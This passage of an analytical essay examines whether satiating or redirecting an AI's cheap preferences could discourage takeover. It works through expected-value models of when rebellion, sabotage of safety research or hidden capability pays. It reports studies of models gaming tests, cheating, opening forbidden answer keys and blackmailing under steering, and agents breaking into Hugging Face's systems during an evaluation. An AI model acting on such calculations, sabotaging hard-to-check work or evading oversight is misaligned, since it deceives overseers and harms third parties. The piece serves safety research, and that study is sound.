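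Bostrom also caps the AI's utility, in a passage quoted in a chapter summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The first token gives the AI 99 per cent of its maximum utility, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. The AI believes that the risk of losing the next token is at least 2 per cent if it rebels and below 1 per cent if it cooperates. If a failed rebellion costs it every token, rebelling is worth at most 0.98, even if success would secure all the tokens forever. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first token alone, so the AI prefers to cooperate, by a very narrow margin.

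The same comparison holds before each later token, because the values being compared shrink in proportion. But this shrinking makes the scheme fragile if the AI has preferences about anything besides tokens. After five tokens, all the remaining tokens together are worth 0.01⁵, or one part in ten billion, so even a faint preference for something else would outweigh them.

Bostrom's main doubt is whether the AI would trust its operators to reward it. It might expect them to change their minds, raise their standards, overlook good work or become unable to provide the reward. If it puts the combined risk at 5 per cent, a rebellion with a 98 per cent chance of success looks better than cooperation. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI's work is good for them.

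Goals that take few resources to satisfy have another possible advantage if the AI suspects that it lives in a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would largely ignore this suspicion, since it could make far more paperclips in a real universe. But an AI that wants 45 virtual paperclips could get them in either place. Suppose this AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is in a simulation whose makers reward only cooperation. It also thinks that, in the real world, rebelling would certainly get it the paperclips and cooperating would do so nine times in ten. Its overall chance of getting them is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 if it cooperates and 0.4 if it rebels. Bostrom concludes that even an AI able to take over the world might refrain. However, this depends on the AI's beliefs about hypothetical simulators, and its operators may be unable to influence or check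 those beliefs.

### How satiation would work

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes offering AIs incentives based on preferences that training gave them by accident. Its main candidate is reward-seeking. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can provide that score without changing the deployed model. Some reward-seekers might instead want a real training update, which developers could calculate with a reward of 1 but never apply to the deployed model. Doing this for every output would add about 70 per cent to the cost of running the model, which could still be acceptable for important work.

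Redwood Research compares such wants to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A hungry dog may obey a trainer who controls all the food, but it may be less helpful than a fed dog when the trainer can't see it or when there is a spilled bag of food nearby. An AI doing safety research that people can't easily check is like the dog out of sight, because it may be able to get a high score by making poor work look good.

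The proposal mainly concerns an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but whose wish to score well makes its research unreliable. If its score were assured, the wish to help might guide more of its work. Redwood Research also hopes that satisfying an AI's wish for reward could stop the scenario in which Alex, an imagined model, eventually seizes control of its rewards. In that scenario, developers catch some of Alex's misbehaviour and train against it, which teaches Alex to avoid detection. After many rounds they see no misbehaviour, although Alex is still subverting their control. A satiated Alex would already have nearly all the reward it wanted, and would lose it if the developers caught it misbehaving.

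### Finding the right payment

To use satiation, developers have to find out what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. Redwood Research proposes an experiment for *preference elicitation*, which means discovering preferences by asking about them or by offering choices. The steps are as follows:

1. Take a task of the kind the AI will do in deployment.
2. Fix a neutral outcome that the AI receives if the developers catch it misbehaving, such as the average reward from recent training.
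3. Choose a *satiation fraction*, U, such as 0.99.
4. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, S, and a lottery. The lottery gives it a probability U of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome. The guaranteed option can include a small bonus for good work.
5. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options, then repeat the experiment with other tasks.

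In deployment, the developers give the AI S whenever it appears to cooperate. The lottery represents subversion, which could get the AI either everything it wants or only the neutral outcome.

Suppose the value an AI places on its score is proportional to the score, the neutral outcome is a score of 0.6 and the best possible score is 1. With a satiation fraction of 0.99, the lottery has an average score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996, so the AI values it as much as a guaranteed score of 0.996. An AI with different preferences would accept a different guaranteed reward, so developers have to observe its choices instead of assuming a formula. They don't need the AI to describe its preferences accurately, provided that the choices are real and the developers deliver whatever they promise.

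The neutral outcome is mild so that the arrangement doesn't depend on a threat. In an essay on shaping the options open to advanced AIs, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against punishing them, partly because they may have moral interests and partly because threats between powerful agents could lead to terrible conflicts. He is more comfortable with withholding a benefit, in the way that you can stop paying a plumber who steals from you without trying to hurt him.

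The experiment works best for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. An AI might instead want developers to permanently store its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. They will either store the weights or not, so they can't honestly offer a different chance of storage in each of a hundred lotteries. They would have to rely more on hypothetical choices or on what the AI tells them. Redwood Research notes that some existing models may prefer not to be retired, or may want to keep a public voice through a blog.

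### When takeover would still pay

Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the AI and its favourite cheap outcome be worth 1. The elicitation experiment makes the guaranteed payment worth U. If the AI believes with probability t that the developers will pay, and otherwise expects only the neutral outcome, cooperating is worth t × U. A takeover that succeeds with probability p is worth p, if success brings the favourite outcome and failure the neutral one. The AI's break-even probability is therefore

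p* = t × U

With a satiation fraction of 0.99 and 90 per cent trust, takeover is attractive only if its chance of success is above about 89 per cent (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891). If the AI's ordinary work gave it an outcome worth only 0.3, a chance above 30 per cent would be enough.

Developers can raise this threshold more by earning trust than by paying more. Raising the satiation fraction to 0.999 increases the threshold only from 89.1 to 89.9 per cent, while raising trust from 90 to 99 per cent increases it to 98 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, even a payment that satisfied the AI completely couldn't raise the threshold above 50 per cent. The formula also treats each task separately. An AI that counted future payments would have the same extra reason to protect them as the patient AI in the garden.

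Overconfidence weakens this protection, as it does in the garden. The elicitation experiment can't reveal an AI's overconfidence, because the developers tell the AI the odds of each lottery. Before attempting a takeover, it would have to judge its own abilities. Redwood Research thinks overconfidence is plausibly common, because current AIs confidently attempt problems too hard for them to finish reliably in one go. Monitoring could limit the damage from a doomed takeover attempt, but paying the AI more would do little to prevent one.

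The AI's confidence could also be justified. If it really has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, that chance exceeds any threshold the developers can realistically set. Redwood Research accepts that satiation won't keep AIs vastly more powerful than humanity under control, and recommends it mainly for earlier systems.

### Two trials with Claude Opus 4.6

The Redwood Research proposal includes two informal trials with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The author gave the model a draft of the proposal and a history question about the Stamp Act of 1765. The model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The author was willing to spend up to $50 on that thing in the first trial and $60 in the second.

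In the first trial, the model denied having lasting desires for reward, money or praise, but chose the donation and named the Against Malaria Foundation. The choice is almost uninformative, because the trial's design accidentally made the donation at least as good as anything the lottery offered. In the second trial, the model refused to choose, saying it would only be imitating what a helpful AI would say. It answered the history question in both trials.

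These denials could be accurate, or the model could have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences. In the second trial, according to a summary of its reasoning, the model remarked that it isn't a reward-seeker that "secretly wants a number to go up". This might be an honest self-description or an attempt to avoid a bad impression. The two are harder to tell apart because the model had first read a document about unintended preferences.

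The trials also didn't carry out the procedure they were meant to illustrate. The author didn't vary the payment to find a point of indifference, used one history question instead of a range of real tasks, and worked through a chat interface with no way to offer the model a training reward. The author also reports giving the promised $55 to GiveDirectly, although the model in the published transcript had picked the Against Malaria Foundation. This may be an error in the write-up, but developers who want an AI to trust them would need to keep more careful records.

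### Preferences that payment leaves untouched

An AI may have an ambitious preference that it doesn't reveal in any experiment. Redwood Research gives the simplified example of an AI whose motives are 90 per cent cheaply satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the cheaply satisfied part, the AI may act almost as if it were entirely ambitious, except that it still has a strong reason to avoid getting caught.

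Suppose that nine-tenths of what an AI cares about is its score and one-tenth is long-term power. It could sabotage a piece of safety research in a way that lowers its score by 0.2 and advances its goal of long-term power by 0.5, both on scales from 0 to 1. If the developers don't satiate the AI and have no chance of detecting the sabotage, it loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and gains only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it does the work properly. If they guarantee it a score of 0.99 without a bonus, poor work doesn't lower its score unless they catch it, so it gains 0.05 from undetected sabotage.

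The guaranteed score still discourages sabotage that the developers are likely to notice. It is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, to this AI, and the risk of losing it would outweigh the gain from sabotage if the chance of detection were above about 5 per cent. But errors in safety research are hard to notice, which makes it attractive to a saboteur. If the remaining tenth of the AI's motives were a wish to help people, satiation would likewise let that wish guide its work, and the research would probably improve.

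Developers therefore need evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended preferences are cheap, which is harder than finding a few cheap ones. Redwood Research replies that specialists already look for ambitious motives when they audit models, and that a small remaining risk needn't rule out satiation everywhere. For instance, developers could satiate only some copies of a model, or use satiation only where the improvement in safety research would outweigh some risk of sabotage. This reply is reasonable if the AI is too weak to overpower its developers, but it makes satiation depend on auditors, who may miss a well-hidden motive.

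Some ambitious preferences look like cheap ones. An AI may ask for a high reward because it enjoys high rewards, or because it expects the resulting training update to preserve its motives in the model that will do the most important work. Applying the reward to a copy that won't be used would satisfy the first desire but not the second. Developers could offer to reward either the unused copy or the deployed model, and see whether the AI demands a larger reward when it would lose influence over the deployed model. However, an AI with long-term plans might recognise the test and pretend not to care which model is rewarded.

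Other preferences are difficult or risky to satisfy because of their content. An AI might want to disable monitoring or hide errors as an end in itself, and a high score would not substitute for either. It might also care about distant or future events, which its developers have little control over and rivals may have more. If developers get used to tolerating odd but harmless wants, an AI could more easily pass off a dangerous one as a quirk.

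Satiation may also remove useful evidence. An unsatisfied AI might attempt something harmful while it's still weak enough for people to stop it, which could alert them to the danger. A reader raised this objection to a related plan, to make AIs averse to risk, in comments published by Forethought, a research organisation. The reply was that an AI could be paid for showing convincing evidence that it or other AIs were misaligned, which would serve as a similar warning without the damage. Carlsmith suggests asking for evidence that people can check. For example, an AI that says it has been hiding an ability can demonstrate it. Evidence of a hidden motive would be harder to verify, and a confession might persuade fewer people than an attack.

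### Whether the AI would believe the offer

Carlsmith divides credibility into two parts: making the promise true and giving the AI enough evidence that it's true. Developers can easily do the first when the promised reward is a score at the end of a task, because they control the scoring and can give it immediately. Guaranteeing an AI legal rights or a share of future wealth would be much harder, since later governments and companies might not honour the agreement. Satiation has an advantage here because its rewards are small and quick.

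The second part is difficult because developers control much of what an AI sees and learns. Redwood Research points out that an AI could reasonably suspect developers of planting any of its beliefs, including its memory that they satisfied its preferences in the past. It might also think that developers are satisfying its preferences only while they need its trust, and will stop just before its work becomes unnecessary.

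Developers' past behaviour gives AIs reason to doubt their offers. In an Anthropic experiment that Carlsmith describes, researchers promised to deploy a model if it revealed its true goal, and to let it spend at least three-fifths of its time on coding. Carlsmith believes they didn't keep this promise. He suggests reserving a special channel for honest offers and never using it for tests or tricks. He is fairly optimistic that AIs can come to trust honest offers, because a very capable AI should be good at discovering the truth. Such an AI would also notice if a developer intended to cheat.

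An AI may also distrust what developers will do with the information. An honest answer about its preferences might lead them to retrain it or switch it off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a similar problem with a model in which people test an AI's capability before deciding whether to keep it running. If they halt every AI that displays high capability, a capable AI gets 0 by being honest. By hiding its capability, a misaligned one gets

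(1 − η)V − ζ

where V is what it gains from continuing, η is the chance that the test exposes it and ζ is the cost of hiding. If V is 1, η is 0.2 and ζ is 0.1, hiding is worth 0.7.

An aligned AI gains at least as much from hiding, because it also values the good it could do for people if it continued operating. Both types therefore hide, and the test doesn't help people tell them apart. The model concerns capability, but AIs could have the same reason to conceal cheap preferences. In the numerical example, a developer could make honesty more attractive to the misaligned AI by giving it a reward worth more than 0.7 for a truthful display. Redwood Research similarly argues that an AI might reveal a cheap preference even if this led developers to withdraw the AI from use, provided they could still satisfy the preference afterwards.

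Other groups might make the AI a better offer. Carlsmith considers an alliance of AIs that tries to recruit another AI with its own promises, which could lead to a bidding war. Satiation limits what the alliance can add, since the developers already provide 99 per cent of what would satisfy the AI's cheap preferences. But if the AI trusts the developers only 90 per cent, an alliance that offers the full amount can win by convincing the AI that it has more than an 89 per cent chance of both succeeding and keeping its promise. A rival that offers less could still win if it has a better reputation.

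### Why payment needs another safeguard

Carlsmith's main objection to relying on rewards is that a sufficiently dominant AI could get the same reward, and more of it, by taking control. He compares this to offering a man called Bob money to do a job. The offer makes a difference mainly if Bob can't easily steal the money or is somewhat unwilling to steal. Bob might also accept if he wants the money now and stealing it would take time.

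Economics offers a simple way to put this comparison into numbers. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about people and wants zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc for a net benefit E or steal it for a larger benefit S. If people punish the theft and take back the zinc, the AI suffers a loss P:

S > E > −P

People will punish an AI for stealing only if doing so would harm them less than accepting the theft. The AI will therefore trade if it expects punishment and steal if it doesn't.

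Thompson treats punishment as either certain or absent, but one can extend the model to an AI that might escape detection. Suppose people catch the thief with probability q and take back the zinc but impose no other punishment. Theft is then worth (1 − q) × S, and the AI will trade if E is larger. If trade is worth half as much as successful theft, people need to stop more than half of thefts. If satiation raises the value of trade to 99 per cent of S, they need to stop only slightly more than one in a hundred. If q is zero, no trade worth less than S is enough. Satiation can therefore make weak safeguards much more effective, but it can't fully replace them.

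Thompson goes on to ask what would happen without effective punishment. If people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI, the local AI may take only part of their zinc so that they stay. If they can't leave, it may tax them, because people who lose everything will produce less later. Let T be the AI's income from moderate taking in each period, s its income in every period after a complete theft, and δ its discount factor. In both cases, the AI limits what it takes if

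δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it does so when its discount factor is at least 0.5. A less patient AI takes everything at once.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, who protect themselves by producing just enough to live on. If the AI wants more zinc, it must pay them in advance. If a completed trade is worth 5 to it and ignoring people is worth 3, it will pay as long as it values delayed zinc at least 60 per cent as much as immediate zinc. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

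Impatience made the AI in the garden safer, but it makes the AI in Thompson's model more dangerous, because theft there brings an immediate gain and reduces later income. Developers who shorten an AI's time horizon to discourage a slow takeover might therefore make a quick theft more attractive, unless they also block the theft or pay the AI enough not to steal.

The later versions of the model also depend on people producing something the AI needs. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at making zinc could gain more by using its computing power for something else. However, people need land and energy to make the zinc, and the AI might have better uses for those too. An AI that wants only a high score would have even less reason to keep people productive after a takeover, because it would not need their zinc once it controlled the scoring computer and a reliable supply of electricity.

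## What experiments and incidents show about current models

Redirection and satiation both require developers to find something an AI wants that they can supply using few resources. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, Richard Ren and colleagues measured what language models prefer, then constructed euphorics, which are texts and images that a model prefers to nearly everything else on offer. Displaying a euphoric takes almost no resources, so developers could easily fill an internal environment with them. Experiments with euphorics are therefore some of the closest evidence on whether current models would find such an environment attractive.

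### How the study measured preferences

Ren and colleagues tested 56 models. They collected transcripts of many kinds of conversation, including creative work, clerical chores, users in distress and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, the researchers showed a model two transcripts, labelled as though it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They made similar comparisons with images and audio clips.

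From these choices they estimated a utility function for each model. Their method gives every experience an average value μ and a spread σ, and treats the model as though it drew a value at random for each experience and picked the higher one. In the standard form of this method, the chance that the model prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A has an average value of 1, B has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model prefers A about 76 per cent of the time. If A's average is 3, it does so about 98 per cent of the time. No set of values fits a model that often prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a good fit is evidence of consistent preferences. Larger models had more consistent ones.

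To compare these utilities with other measures, the researchers asked each of 42 models to rate its happiness from 1 to 7. The correlation between ratings and choices averaged a moderate 0.47, meaning that one measure accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other, but the measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more often in conversations with very negative scores.

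The Center for AI Safety reports scores on a scale where zero separates good experiences from bad ones. A user's good personal news scored +2.30, creative and intellectual work +1.32, and debugging +0.70. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, a user in crisis −1.34, and a jailbreak attempt −1.63. A developer could supply the highest-scoring activities cheaply, for instance by having a second model play an appreciative user. However, the scale only compares conversations with one another, so it doesn't show how a model would rank any of them against money or computing power.

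### Euphoric images and texts

To make a euphoric image, Ren and colleagues began with a square of random noise. They calculated how a slight change to each pixel would alter the model's preference for the image, then changed all the pixels a little in the direction that raised it:

new image = old image + step size × direction in which preference rises fastest

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, gives figures for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a model that accepts pictures and text. The image's score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5 in a 500-step run.

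The finished images look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a garden with deer and butterflies. When the researchers had a model rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

To create the texts, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with the model's preference in a hypothetical comparison as the reward. The text for Qwen 2.5 72B describes warm sunlight, freshly baked bread, laughing friends and a cup of tea. In settings that the Center for AI Safety calls contrived, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

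These rankings may only reflect how pleasant the model finds each input, because the model is reading a statement that cancer is cured, not choosing whether to cure it. A person who would rather look at a photograph of a kitten than a headline about a medical breakthrough wouldn't necessarily give up the breakthrough for the photograph. A developer who wants to redirect an AI needs to know what it would give up, and these rankings may not show that.

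Euphorics affected more than the choices that the researchers had optimised them for. According to the walk-through, models that saw euphoric images rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3, and wrote more cheerfully. With euphoric images, the share of conversations in a fixed set that didn't leave a model with a clearly negative score rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed, so a model could plausibly receive euphorics and still do useful work.

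The Center for AI Safety takes these joint changes as evidence that its measures reflect a single underlying property. A less interesting explanation also fits. If an image looks to the model like kittens and smiling faces, the model might rate it highly, report being happy and write cheerfully because all three responses suit cheerful content, even if it doesn't want to see the image again.

### Returning to the euphoric

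Ren and colleagues tested this by letting models act on their preferences. They offered a model four options that looked alike. One led to a euphoric image, one to an attractive natural image, one to an unattractive natural image, and one to a *dysphoric*, an image optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to learn by trial which option led where. It tried each once in the first four rounds, then chose freely.

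*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked the euphoric option 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent. Choosing at random would give 25 per cent. These choices are stronger evidence of a preference than any rating, because the models had to discover which option produced the euphoric and then keep choosing it.

The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior". In people, addiction usually means continuing a behavior at the expense of health, work or money. These models gave up only the chance to see a less attractive picture. Like the curious agents watching television, they never had to choose between the attraction and an outside plan, and they couldn't obtain more of it or protect their supply. The result therefore supports the second premise of redirection only in its weakest form and has no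 bearing on the third.

The rates are also low for a safety measure. If an AI chose its internal environment over a harmful alternative 82 per cent of the time, and each choice were independent, it would have about a 14 per cent chance (0.82¹⁰) of doing so ten times in a row. Some of the models' other choices were probably exploration, which would become rarer as they learned, but a developer would need to show that.

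Measuring how much a model will give up for its preferred option would be more informative. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung propose combining a model's stated preferences with behavioural tests. To apply this to redirection, researchers could let a model stay in a virtual setting it likes, deduct points from its main-task score for each hour it stays, and raise the deduction until it leaves. A model that leaves when the deduction reaches two points an hour would presumably also leave for an outside plan that it expected to earn three points an hour.

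### Euphorics as bribes

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues gave models requests that they would normally refuse, along with a euphoric image as a reward for complying, a dysphoric image as a threat, or a neutral image for comparison. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that models exposed to euphorics became more willing to comply when promised further exposure. The increase was small, and the walk-through puts it at no more than 10 percentage points in most cases and usually below 5. Compliance was lowest with the dysphoric images, so the threats don't seem to have worked.

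This result is small, but it counts against redirection, because an AI that strongly wants something will do more for whoever can supply it. Suppose an AI values a simulated garden at 91, as the patient AI did in the earlier calculation, and regards complying with a harmful request as a loss of 10. Anyone who can raise its chance of keeping the garden by more than 10/91, or about 11 percentage points, can get it to comply. If the AI valued the garden at only 20, they would have to raise the chance by more than 50 points. Developers who make the garden more attractive therefore keep the AI away from outside resources but also make it easier to bribe.

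Two facts limit this danger. First, an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, so an attacker would have to make euphorics for each model they want to influence. The method for images also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an attacker would need to steal unless the developers had published the weights. Second, Ren and colleagues offered models something they would not otherwise get. An AI that already had all the euphorics it wanted would gain nothing from more, which is the idea behind Redwood Research's satiation proposal, though a person who could cut off the supply could still influence it.

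Something similar seems to happen with visible scores. Feedbagel (2026), a news aggregator, summarises a June 2026 paper on "reward-channel addiction". The researchers trained agents on harmless money-making tasks in a synthetic environment called MoneyWorld, where the agents could see a balance or score. The agents pursued the displayed number at the expense of the real task. They abandoned safe actions when the display rewarded unsafe ones, and behaved safely again once the researchers hid it. This is encouraging for redirection because agents like these would probably follow a score into a simulation, but they would follow it out just as readily if somebody else controlled the display.

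The closest thing to a direct test of redirection is a small project described in the 2026 forum post *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, whose author was new to AI safety research. The author gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro 20 easy programming problems with contradictory tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and told it to pass "by any means necessary". It cheated in 83 of 100 attempts. The rate rose to 99 per cent when the author promised it a euphoric text for not cheating, and to 97 per cent when the author threatened it with a dysphoric text for cheating.

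The offer resembles redirection because it asks the model to give up a forbidden way of reaching its goal in return for something internal that takes few resources to provide. It failed completely, but perhaps for reasons that have little to do with redirection. The author took the euphoric from the text made for Qwen 2.5 72B, so it may not have appealed to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The author also suspects that mentioning cheating gave the model the idea. Another version offering a worthless reward, such as a page of bus times, could have shown how much of the increase in cheating came from the mention alone.

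### Frustration and rule-breaking

Developers might influence an AI's behaviour more by changing how well its work is going than by giving it treats. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. They define a model's *functional welfare* as the behaviours and dispositions that resemble signs of high or low welfare in people or animals, and that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. The definition doesn't require the model to be conscious.

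The researchers lowered Gemma's functional welfare by rejecting its answers. In one setting, Gemma tried to solve impossible puzzles and always received the reply "Still wrong. Think harder." In another, its answers to ordinary requests were rejected in the same way. In a third, a second model dismissed Gemma's work and kept changing the requirements. A separate language model scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10. The table shows the average score over 12 scenarios in each setting, next to scores from matched conversations designed not to frustrate Gemma.

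| Setting | Rejections | Frustration after rejection | Frustration in matched conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Critic who changes the requirements | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |

Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the model opportunities to misbehave in 72 new scenarios. It could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or give up. It misbehaved in 49 per cent of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65 per cent after seven rejections. Nearly all the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

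Opening the answer key resembles instrumental resource acquisition on a small scale, since the model took something it wasn't allowed to have in order to help with its task. It did this more often when permitted methods kept failing. This suggests that internal environments could be useful even without euphorics, because an AI that regularly succeeds at its tasks may have less reason to look for forbidden help. Similarly, cheating in the DeepSeek test fell from 83 to 67 per cent when the instructions warned that some tests might be impossible and asked the model to write the best solution it could and explain the problem.

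It isn't clear that frustration caused the rule-breaking. Jhaveri and colleagues used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity such as frustration from a network's internal activity. An increase of one standard deviation on the frustration probe went with odds of misbehaviour about 1.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. But when they changed the internal activity directly, a method called *steering*, a push towards desperation slightly reduced misbehaviour, about as much as a push in a random direction did. They describe their pushes as small and regard this result as only weak evidence against a causal role. Seven rejections also give a model a practical reason to look at the answers, whether or not it has anything like frustration.

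Other researchers have found larger effects with stronger steering or in other models. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent. In the same study, according to Williams, steering towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less common. The happiness result gives some support to the idea of making an AI safer by making it happy, but the sadness result suggests that the pleasantness of the emotion isn't what reduces blackmail.

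Further training also lowered Gemma's frustration. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, narrated in a calm tone, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a mistake. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. Neutral narration had a similar effect, so the calm tone wasn't essential. To check whether the training had changed more than the model's style, they gave the original and fine-tuned models the same conversations, each with seven rejections. The original misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases and the model trained on neutral narration in 48 per cent. But most of this improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the training seems to have made the model better behaved in general rather than specifically more resilient.

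Jhaveri and colleagues trained one copy of the model to have a joyful personality, which lowered its frustration by 2.11 points. This copy, the most cheerful version, caught 24.5 per cent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 per cent for the original. They conclude that developers should keep functional welfare within a harmless range instead of raising it as far as possible, partly because very high states may make a model too compliant. For redirection, this is a reason to doubt that an AI surrounded by things it loves would also work carefully. All of these results come from one model.

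### Whether the measurements reveal wants

*Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects most of this kind of research. As Jhaveri and colleagues explain the criticism, developers shape a model and its signs of welfare in the same training process, so they can produce or remove those signs at will. If a developer overestimates a capability, the model will eventually fail in use, but no comparable failure would expose a bad measure of welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare exists only to the extent that it helps predict behaviour, so if developers can train away one sign and leave everything else unchanged, there was no such state.

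The criticism is a useful warning about redirection even if the reply succeeds. A developer could train a model to say it loves its simulated garden and to rate the garden 7 out of 7 without changing what the model would do when it found an unlocked server. Only its behaviour in situations unlike its training would show whether it preferred the garden.

Williams asks whether current models have functional *valence*, meaning states that do what pleasantness and unpleasantness do in people and animals, whether or not the models feel anything. He examines the work of Ren and colleagues, the Anthropic study and a study by Han and colleagues. Han's group trained a small model to navigate a maze where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. The difference between the model's activity on successful and unsuccessful paths also tracked success in unrelated tasks, such as mathematics questions.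 Steering the model's activity towards the successful pattern made it more confident and less likely to refuse requests.

He accepts that all three groups found internal states that vary from positive to negative, come in degrees and respond systematically to the model's input. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, a probe predicted which experience a model would prefer with 82.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as the utilities estimated from its choices. But these states could also be preferences without pleasure, or judgements about what is good. They could even be the model's beliefs about the feelings of a character it is playing, much as an actor can keep track of his character's pain without feeling it.

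Pleasantness also affects action in a distinctive way, by motivating people and animals to continue or repeat whatever produced it. Williams finds less evidence of this in the three studies than of changes in how models write. The repeated-choice experiment seems to come closest to showing it, since the models went back to the option that had produced the euphoric.

Redirection doesn't require everything Williams is looking for. A preference that the model acts on would be enough, even without any pleasantness. It would be more troubling if the model merely judged the garden to be lovely, because it might then have no inclination to stay there, just as a person can admire a monastery without wanting to become a monk. It would also be troubling if the preference belonged to a character, because a jailbreak that replaced the assistant with another character might remove it. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher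 at New York University who works on the moral status of AI, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether the models express feelings of their own or represent what a helpful assistant would feel.

### The Hugging Face incident

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the models could access. An incident in July 2026 shows what agents may do when they can access more. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

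If that is right, the agents attacked a real company because they wanted a good score. Redirection and satiation are supposed to make use of wants like this, which take few resources to satisfy, yet the agents looked outside their environment for information that might help them score well. This supports the objection to the third premise.

The incident is weaker evidence about the agents' ultimate goals, since an agent trying to complete its task or satisfy the people who set it would study the scorer just as a reward-seeker would. METR's judgement also doesn't imply that the agents sought lasting power, since knowing how one evaluation works is of little use once it is over. The evaluation tested skill at attacking computer systems, which probably made a break-in more likely than it would be for an agent doing bookkeeping.

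Supporters of satiation could argue that agents with a guaranteed high score would have had no reason to investigate the scorer. The incident doesn't test this, because none of the agents had such a guarantee. Giving every agent full marks would also make the marks useless as a measure of performance, so developers would have to record the true results separately and convince the agents that these had no effect on their reward.

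### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described here tests whether giving a model an internal environment it prefers makes it acquire fewer outside resources. Ren and colleagues measured preferences among inputs, and Jhaveri and colleagues measured small acts of rule-breaking without offering the model anything to enjoy. The DeepSeek test did make the model an offer, but it tempted the model to cheat on a programming problem rather than to acquire resources.

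Researchers could run a more direct test in a sealed copy of an office network. Each agent would have a long task and would come across things it had no permission to use, such as a password for extra servers or an account with money in it. Some agents would also have access to a simulation that earlier tests had shown they liked, and others to a dull one, to separate the effect of the preference from the effect of having something else to do. If 20 per cent of agents with the dull simulation took extra resources, compared with 10 per cent of those with the attractive one, about 200 runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

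To test the third premise, the researchers would have to threaten the simulation. They could let the agent discover that its operators planned to shut the simulation down the next day, then see whether it used the password to make a copy. An agent that ignores spare servers while its simulation is safe might take them immediately if the simulation were threatened. Knowing how patient the agent is would also help. Ren told Gioino that models prefer smaller sums of money now to larger sums later, although he knows of no laboratory that trains them to. If they discounted time in a simulation the same way, they would have less reason to protect it, but a hypothetical choice about money is poor evidence that they would.

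Reducing the rate at which an agent takes forbidden resources from 20 to 10 per cent would be scientifically interesting but useless as a safeguard on its own. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent does so in fewer than one run in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 runs with no cases. They would also need some assurance that the agent hadn't recognised the simulated office as a test.

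## Whether the preference survives training, selection and growing capability

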